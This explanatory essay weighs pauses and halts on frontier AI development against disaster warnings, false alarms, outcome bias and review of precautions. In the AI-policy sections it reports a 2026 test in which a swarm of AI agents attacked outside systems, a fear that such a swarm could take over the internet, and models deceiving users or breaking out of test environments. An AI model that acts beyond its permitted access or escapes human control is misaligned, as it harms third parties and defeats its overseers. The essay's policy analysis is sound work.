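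The second warning, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for much more. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but gave no probabilities or dates, so a year without these harms could not refute it. The same was true of the Air Staff's use of "might" before the war.

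No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer. The feared catastrophe has not happened. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) call the letter premature in hindsight because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show researchers how dangerous ones might behave. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

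Both criticisms are about timing, and neither shows that the danger was imaginary. In July 2026, a month after Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside computer systems during a test, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. The attack makes the letter's concern about control look more reasonable, but a six-month pause in training in 2023 would probably have taught researchers little about agents that did not yet exist.

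### The case for an early halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wants an international halt that could last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Many of the strongest models of 2025 had used slightly more than the upper limit, so the ban would have applied at once.

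They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so anyone who plans to stop just in time may stop too late. That mistake is also hard to undo. Before a dangerous model exists, governments only need to control training. Afterwards, they also have to control everyone who can run it, and a model that can do AI research may find ways to build its successors with fewer chips.

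Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without any monitoring. They would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs.

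*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also favors a limit on computation over a tripwire based on dangerous abilities. Tests can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, while officials can measure computation before training begins. The paper proposes using broad tests of ability to decide how far to lower the limit as algorithms improve.

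Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these drawbacks. Minimax regret would favor a halt if extinction is the largest possible regret, however unlikely it is.

A halt might also come decades too soon, because nobody knows when models will become dangerous, and it would be difficult to end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a years-long record of solved problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and an established consensus that the methods work. Researchers would have to build that record on weaker models, and sceptics could always say that stronger ones will behave differently. Without a more precise rule for restarting development, the halt could continue after the danger has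 passed.

### Conditional pauses

A conditional pause would make if-then commitments binding on every developer. Compared with an immediate halt, it would give researchers stronger models to study during the pause. Less unused computing power would also build up, so progress would be less likely to jump when the pause ended.

The main weakness of tying a pause to a milestone is that the pause may never happen. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, warns that by the time everyone agrees a milestone has arrived, developers may have passed more dangerous ones. The group would start slowing development sharply at about the "Automated Coder", the point at which companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030.

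They disagree about whether to slow development sharply today. Starting early would add more time before the Automated Coder than after it, and the months after it may matter more. But it would set a precedent and teach officials how to run a pause. They all favour trying a moderate version immediately, such as requiring companies to spend 5% to 20% of their computing power on safety research and publish the results.

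*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building up the government's ability to regulate competently later. Waiting keeps that option open only if governments do build that ability, and if they don't, they would be as unprepared as Armero was.

### The case for continuing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He now argues that a long delay is dangerous too, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes him reversing a well-known slogan to say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today will die without a huge advance in medicine, and superintelligence might bring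 one.

In a simplified version of the argument, people now alive would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,000 if it arrived safely. Building it would then lengthen their lives on average as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 96%.

The best date to go ahead depends on how quickly waiting reduces the risk. About 0.75% of people die each year, so waiting a year means that 0.75% of those now alive miss the benefit. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a year's wait is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If safety research would lower it by 2 points in the first year, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third, they would do best to wait two years and then go ahead.

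Bostrom's own models also account for quality of life and for people valuing later years less. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

The result depends heavily on the assumed gain in lifespan. If superintelligence would give people 50 more years of life instead of 1,000, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe falls from 96% to 20%. The argument also counts only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is so much worse than a delay that a far longer wait could be justified. In his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left this wider view out and that anyone choosing a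 date should consider other factors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt for different reasons. He thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and is unnecessary because developers can make AI safe. He still wants the industry to slow down. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to research how to make later models more capable.

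Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A limit on everyone's progress could protect its lead. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else decide, but it does not show that the limit is a mistake.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out what a pause would have to achieve by imagining a regulator who promises that the risk of catastrophe will stay below a monthly ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than a year late. The one-year limit is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American development halted.

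The scenario runs from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Gan adds up the risk month by month. If H is the total of the monthly rates, the probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Each month of operating a model adds some risk, and so does each step to a stronger model. Slowing down adds months of operation without removing any steps, so delay by itself can make people less safe. Delay helps if safety research produces knowledge that lowers the risk from every later model.

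The two promises can conflict, as the scenario's figures show:

1. The ceiling is just under 5% a month for three companies together. Without any safety research, operating the final model would create about 57 times that much risk.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the risk about 5.8 times.
3. At the productivity Gan assumes, one halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months.
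4. The regulator has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

A real plan needs somewhat higher productivity, because the company must also develop the models. In Gan's plan, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. With this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value.

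At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If the assumed productivity is correct, the chance is 2%. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value of five years of services. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the assumed level could choose a plan with 7.5 months of initial research. Customers would then lose 4.1% of five-year value and about half of two-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

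These figures depend on assumed inputs. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% "for the sake of example" and guessed that good regulation could reduce it to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would produce that reduction. The 8% is therefore calculated from an illustrative number and isn't an estimate of the danger.

Gan notes that other forecasters put the risk much lower, with one group at 25% by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers at 5% to 10%. If every risk in the scenario were scaled down proportionally so that the full-speed risk was 25%, the first plan would reduce it to less than 2%. Customers would still lose 13% of five-year value, but the risk would fall by about 23 percentage points instead of 67.

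In the scenario, pausing for a year at the start and moving research computing to safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If instead stronger models gradually make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date, the best time to pause is about nine months in. The gain from waiting is small, with a final risk of 27% compared with 30% for pausing at the start.

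Pausing too late is much worse than pausing too early. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and in the basic version a pause that begins after month 16.7 adds more risk than it removes. Regulators who are unsure of the best month should choose an earlier one. But the scenario starts when the Automated Coder arrives, so this result does not support a pause in 2023.

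### Pausing alone or with a rival

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country racing to catch up with a leader that is six months ahead. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. A leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. Scher and colleagues expect an American pause to gain only about six months.

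In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year and does safety research, and to 27% if both pause. The rival's agreement therefore makes little difference to a one-year pause, but it allows a longer one. The risk falls to 7% after a joint pause of two years and 2.3% after three.

All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone else. If the follower's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% risk. The lower figures therefore carry little weight for a reader who doubts that the danger ends with the first country.

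Each country would also be tempted to cheat. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to a country, successful cheating is worth 3.2, and an open race, which also follows if a country is caught cheating, is worth 1. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. That is less than cooperation is worth once q exceeds about 32%, so inspectors need not catch every cheat.

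Countries have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on, because chips keep improving and multiplying. A follower that cheated at the start could reach the leader's level in 12 months, but it would need only 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 after two. Faster detection costs more, and after 18.9 months it would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would fail from the start if it cost twice as much.

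Gan says there is no evidence for choosing the values that the countries place on survival and control, so these dates are illustrations too. In the model, a leader overtaken during a three-year pause still finishes first after resuming development. So cheating is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it against its rival.

Losing the lead may also make people reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' unsafe choices to their position in the race and their opponents' behaviour. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and a short game is weak evidence about governments. But the findings suggest that a leader that has paused should resume development before it is overtaken, while it can still be careful.

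### What each kind of pause loses if the forecast is wrong

A speed limit slows development without stopping it. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a technology that people learn about both by developing it and by waiting. Developing it is risky because they cannot undo it, but while they wait they go without its benefits. Holding back now lets them stop later if they get bad news about the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a limit which adjusts as people learn works well regardless of what the company developing the technology wants or how it learns. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

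Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 100, signs of trouble appear at 90, and researchers need four months to recognise them. If scores rise by 5 points a month, models will be at 110 by then. If a regulator limits the rise to 2 points a month, they will be at 98, and developers can stop in time. If researchers learn to recognise the signs in two months, the regulator can raise the limit to 4. A halt at 80 would also prevent the disaster, but nobody would see the signs or know where the danger began.

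If there was no danger, the limit of 2 points a month means that going from 80 to 100 takes ten months instead of four. People lose six months of progress, much less than they would under a halt lasting decades.

Gan's first paper allows a closer comparison of measures that each use up to a year of the lead. The last column assumes that the danger is real but that safety research achieves nothing:

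| Measure | Loss if the danger was never serious | Change in the risk if safety research fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt at the start, with all computing serving customers | The next advance comes a year late and later ones somewhat less, but existing services expand | Down 4.7 percentage points |
| Speed limit, set by capping research computing | Delays build up to a year by the final advance | Up 5.4 percentage points |
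| Pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety | The same delays as the full halt, without the extra services | Down 4.7 percentage points |

The speed limit does worst in the last column because companies spend longer operating dangerous models and learn nothing that makes the models safer. The two pauses do better because computing power builds up while they last, so companies later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. That advantage disappears if very rapid progress is itself more dangerous than Gan assumes. The AI Futures Project and Bostrom both worry about such rapid progress.

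A ceiling on monthly risk leaves the length of the delay uncertain, because companies must wait until the risk is low enough. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Either delay is long enough for the rival to take the lead. A pause of fixed length limits the delay but, unlike a ceiling, leaves the final risk uncertain.

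If safety research works roughly as well as Gan assumes, the pause devoted to it is clearly better than the full halt. The research produces methods for testing and controlling models, which would have some use even if the danger proved smaller than feared. A full halt gives customers more of today's services for a year, but companies then resume development knowing much less about how to do it safely than they would after the research pause.

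The case for a safety pause is therefore strongest shortly before AI can automate its own development, if the pause has a fixed end date and the closest rival is at least a year behind. The case is weak if nobody knows how to use the time. Governments could test this cheaply by adopting the AI Futures Project's minimum for safety research now and measuring how much it reduces known failures. If a year of that research barely changed how often models deceived their users or broke out of test environments, a longer pause to continue it would be hard to justify.

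## Judging the decision afterwards and keeping warnings credible

In June 2026 officials in Wellington, New Zealand, ordered people to leave coastal homes because forecasters expected a dangerous swell, and hundreds left. A buoy recorded a wave about 10 metres high, but damage on shore was limited, and critics asked whether officials had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, reply that scientists could be confident about the size of the waves but not about flooding at any one place, which also depends on the tide and the shape of the coast. They want agencies to publish a review after each emergency, as California requires.

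A fair review depends on what officials wrote down at the time. They should record the event they feared, when they expected it, how likely they thought it was, the costs and benefits of each option, and why they rejected the others. Without this record, a reviewer of the 1976 evacuation on Guadeloupe would have to choose between Tomblin's 12.5% and the prefect's public near-certainty. In the running example, the town's officials might record a 10% chance of disaster by Sunday, a cost of 50 for leaving, and an estimate that leaving would prevent 80% of a loss of 1,000. They might add that the town could not wait for Friday's forecast because the buses needed two days. A reviewer can check all of this without knowing what happened on Sunday.

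### Testing many forecasts together

One quiet Sunday says little about whether 10% was right, so reviewers have to pool forecasts. Suppose the town's forecasters have made 160:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Disasters expected | Disasters that came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 5 |

The forecasters expected 12 disasters and nine happened. Well-calibrated forecasters would see nine or fewer about one time in five, so the total is no cause for concern. The middle row looks worse, but if the true chance was 10% each time, there would be one disaster or none about 8% of the time. Reviewers should watch that group but not yet tell the forecasters to lower their figures.

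With a threshold of 6.25%, the town acted on the 60 forecasts of 10% or 30%. Disaster came in six of those cases, so the other 54 precautions (90%) were false alarms. The town spent 3,000 on all 60 precautions and saved 4,800, which left it 1,800 better off than if it had never acted.

The forecasters had expected ten disasters in those 60 alarms, so 83% should have been false. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, point out that the expected share of false alarms depends on more than the threshold.

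Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who gave each of the 160 occasions a 5.6% probability of disaster would have matched the overall rate, since nine disasters occurred. But 5.6% is below the town's threshold for acting, so the town would never have acted and would have lost 9,000.

Most towns will never collect 160 forecasts of disaster, but they can pool their records with other towns or ask forecasters to predict smaller things that happen more often, such as the height of next week's tide. Skill at these smaller forecasts does not guarantee skill at predicting disasters, but it is better evidence of it than the outcome of a single evacuation.

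### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though the doctor knew the same things in both versions. If survivors live to 70 on average, the operation adds nearly four years after counting the deaths, so operating was reasonable whether or not the man survived.

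Across seven such pairs, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, the failed version higher 9% of the time, and both the same in the remaining cases. Every student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably hid some of the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, had separate groups read about a success or a failure, and found a larger effect. Even people who said that outcomes should not count gave lower ratings after a failure.

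When reviewers do not know what the decision-maker knew, they can fairly treat the outcome as evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey observe that it is reasonable in such cases to suspect that a bad result was more likely from the start. A written record of what the decision-maker knew removes most of the reason to judge by the outcome. An outcome can also improve the next forecast, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows what is in it.

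The bias can make officials look better as well as worse. If a town ignores a 30% forecast and nothing happens, it has still made a bad decision, but nobody is likely to hold an inquiry. Telling people to disregard the outcome doesn't seem to be enough, so reviewers should, if possible, grade the decision before they learn how it turned out.

### The Year 2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs and replacements. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

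Sceptics point out that Italy and some other countries started year 2000 computer repairs late, spent much less and also had few problems. This is evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, but the countries are not directly comparable. Those that relied less on old software had less to repair, and they bought equipment that foreign suppliers had already fixed. Some of the faults that engineers missed did serious harm. In Sheffield, England, a laboratory computer with a date fault miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

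This case is easier to judge than most prevented disasters, because engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program to see whether it failed. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs, each costing 1 to repair, and tests suggest that 10% would fail. If each failure costs 30, repairing everything costs 1,000 and prevents an expected loss of 3,000. If each failure costs only 5, waiting and dealing with failures as they occur is better, because it costs about 500. Repairing a bank's payment system could therefore have been worth the money and repairing its canteen's ordering system wasteful, even though neither failed in January.

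Reviewers of an evacuation or a cull cannot observe what would have happened without it, so they have to look for places that acted late or not at all and ask how else those places differed.

### Why the highest forecasts tend to be too high

Officials act on high forecasts, which may be high because the danger is great or because the forecaster has overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

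*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces calculations of how much the highest estimate overstates an option's value when all the options are equally good. The average overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options and 1.54 with ten.

Suppose ten towns each face a 5% chance of disaster, and the forecasters' estimates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 8%. That is above the 6.25% threshold for evacuating, so at least one town will probably evacuate although none should.

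Suppose A is the option with the highest estimate and B is the option that is really best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does. Which option is really best does not depend on the estimates, so B's average error is zero, and A's average error must be zero or more.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand:

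adjusted estimate = prior average + w × (new estimate − prior average)

When the uncertainty is bell-shaped, the weight w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Suppose the true risk in such situations averages 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 2 points. Then w is one half, an estimate of 8% becomes 6%, and the town should stay. If the errors have a standard deviation of only 1 point, w is 0.8, the same estimate becomes 7.2%, and the town should leave.

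Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities are supposed to come from. Records of past storm tracks can supply them for hurricanes, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Discounting a forecast for the base rate also risks correcting twice, because a good forecaster may already have allowed for it. If disasters follow 8% forecasts about 8% of the time in the pooled record, no further discount is necessary.

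Selection can also affect the inputs to a forecast. For example, the Home Office based its casualty rate on a few unusually deadly raids on Barcelona.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Research on tornadoes gives conflicting answers. Simmons and Sutter studied American casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths where more warnings had been false. They estimate that a national fall in the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that prove false) reduced deaths by 4% to 11% over the period. They also found that false alarms and warning time had about equally large effects on casualties, which suggests that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

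Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people soon after severe storms. In counties with higher false-alarm ratios, fewer people had taken shelter or other protective action. But after controlling for other factors, a county's ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, when roughly three-quarters of tornado warnings were false. People seem unlikely to change their behaviour in response to a ratio they do not notice, so some other difference between the counties may be responsible. Trainor and colleagues urge caution and note that most earlier studies of disasters found no false-alarm effect.

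A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), also found no sign that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. It surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where the average respondent's county had a false-alarm ratio of nearly 90%. The actual ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. But respondents reported their own actions, and because ratios were so high almost everywhere, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

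Memory of a real disaster may matter more than the false-alarm ratio. McCaughey, Mundzir and colleagues (2017), in *Societal acceptance of unnecessary evacuation*, studied Aceh, Indonesia, where a strong earthquake in April 2012 produced no tsunami. In their sample of 800, 86% had evacuated and 94% said they would do so again. The 2004 tsunami had devastated the region. A town without such a memory might react differently, and people who say they would leave may not do so.

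Carnation, a Washington State town of about 2,000 people, is a much worse case. It lies below a dam that supplies Seattle with water. In July 2020 a siren sounded for more than 40 minutes and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Residents sat in traffic believing they were about to drown. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident, and seven more false alarms followed in less than four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. One resident, Collienne Becker, now leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the weekly test, and says she would wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the local senior centre says the experience has left it better prepared.

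A few interviews cannot show how many people in Carnation would ignore the next siren, but the mayor described what people did, which surveys often miss. A siren that repeatedly sounds for no reason gives people good grounds to doubt it. This differs from a hurricane that turns away, which does not show that the forecasters were careless. Repairing the siren would have restored trust without making anyone less safe, while requiring stronger evidence before sounding it would not have fixed the fault.

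Misses also change behaviour. Nautilus describes an online experiment in which people paid for protection over ten simulated seasons. People who often got false alarms spent less on it than those with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, with or without a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts that a season would be safe.

### When falling compliance raises the threshold

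Roulston and Smith extend the cost-loss model to include how the public responds to warnings. In their version of Aesop's fable, six villagers lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total, when they answer the boy's cry, and a wolf would kill sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. But if the villagers stop coming after a few false alarms, that threshold no longer minimises losses.

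In the simplest case, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss. The share of people who comply is assumed to equal the warning threshold, w, so half comply if the forecaster warns at 50%. Warnings issued at or above w cover a share 1 − w² of all expected losses. The share of losses they prevent is therefore:

w × (1 − w²)

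If warnings go out whenever the forecast probability reaches 10%, they cover nearly all the losses, but only a tenth of people respond, so the warnings prevent about 10% of the total. At a threshold of 90%, most people respond, but most losses come without a warning, so warnings prevent only 17%. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents 38%. At the time, Britain's weather service used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

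The near match proves little, because nobody has shown that compliance rises in step with the threshold. Roulston and Smith also try milder assumptions. In one case, the cost-loss ratio is 1%, and compliance is 40% at a threshold of 1% and 79% at a threshold of 30%. The best threshold is then about 30%, and using it can more than halve total costs. But when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces costs by less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain forecasts and there are very few of them.

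Low compliance can raise the threshold even if it has no effect on later warnings. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models an authority that pays a fixed cost to issue an order, however many people obey. Suppose 10 of the town's cost of 50 is a fixed cost for police and buses, and the other 40 is proportional to the number of people who leave. If only half leave, the cost is 30 and the evacuation would save 400, so the threshold rises from 6.25% to 7.5%.

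Their model supports announcing drills in advance, so that people don't mistake them for false alarms, and detecting threats better. Both are safer than raising the warning threshold, which leads to more missed threats. The tornado research gives no firm estimate of how false alarms affect compliance, so it cannot justify raising a threshold from 6% to 58%.

### What voters and courts reward

Politicians may have little to gain from preventing a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending with votes in American counties at the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within one election cycle. One possible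 reason voters don't reward this spending is that they cannot see the damage it prevented.

*Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) likewise finds that prevention plans limit the damage disasters do to public budgets but win no votes. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), however, finds strong survey support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it, even among the groups most opposed. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that survey respondents gave 48% to preparedness, far more than the United States currently spends.

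Both findings could be right. People may sincerely want prevention but not know, on election day, which politician funded a flood wall. Publishing what a precaution cost and what it probably prevented would give them information they could use when they vote.

Officials can also protect themselves from blame by copying others. *A Category 5 Decision*, from NYU Stern, summarises a study of Florida's 67 counties during the storms of 2004 and 2005, which suggests that small counties may follow their neighbours' evacuation orders partly to deflect blame for a mistake. The experts who advise officials worry about blame too. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large dangers because they expected to look alarmist if nothing happened. AI researchers and local policymakers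 showed the same reluctance, which goes beyond a private fear of regret. Letting experts warn anonymously reduced it. If each expert also had a permanent code name, reviewers could check how well calibrated their warnings were without revealing who they are.

In L'Aquila, Italy, officials faced the opposite pressure. By March 2009, small earthquakes had shaken the city for months, and a local technician had alarmed people by predicting a larger one that did not come. On 31 March, a national commission of experts met in the city. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were favourable because they released energy, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Early on 6 April, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

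Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over reassurances given to the public before the earthquake, though much of the foreign press reported that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict it. Relatives said that some of the victims would normally have gone outside after a strong tremor, but stayed in bed that night because of what officials had said. In 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both rulings.

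The evidence available could not have justified evacuating the city, but a danger too unlikely to justify an evacuation can still justify a less burdensome precaution. Suppose the chance of a destructive earthquake that night was one in 1,000, the loss from one would be 1,000 units, and sleeping outside would prevent 400 units of that loss while imposing a burden of 0.2. Sleeping outside is then worthwhile if the chance of an earthquake is above 0.05% (0.2 divided by 400), so on these assumptions residents were right to go out. An honest statement that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible would have left them free to do so.

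Experts may have learned from the prosecutions to tell the public nothing. The prosecutions could also encourage officials to issue a warning after every tremor. Punishing people for false statements, or for failing to pass on what they knew, avoids both problems better than punishing them for a bad outcome.

### A review procedure

The same procedure can apply to an evacuation, a cull or an AI tripwire. For example, a developer might delay releasing a model after a test flags it as possibly dangerous.

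1. Write the record before acting. For the tripwire, it should give the test score, the probability of danger it implies, the cost of the delay, the alternatives and the restart rule. In the earlier example, where one model in 50 was dangerous, a flag implied a probability of 15.5%.

2. Give the record to people who neither made the forecast nor took the decision, and hide the outcome until they have graded it. If the outcome is too well known to hide, they can grade the record alongside similar ones that ended differently.

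3. Find out what kind of quiet outcome it was. The danger may never have existed, it may still be on its way, or the precaution may have removed it. Testers can run the flagged model without its new safeguards in a sealed environment, much as engineers ran unrepaired programs before 2000.

4. Add the forecast to the pool. If five flagged models all prove safe, the developer has learned little, because that would happen 43% of the time even if 15.5% was right. If twenty in a row prove safe, the chance is only about 3%, and the developer should lower its estimate.

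5. Examine some of the occasions when no alarm sounded. The developer should choose a few models at random from those that passed and test them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. Otherwise false alarms will be the only mistakes anyone finds, and every review will push the trigger higher.

6. Explain the result to the people who bore the cost, including the probability at the time. A broken siren or a faulty test needs repair before the next alarm. If the forecast was reasonable and the danger simply did not come, the developer should publish that finding and leave the trigger where it is.
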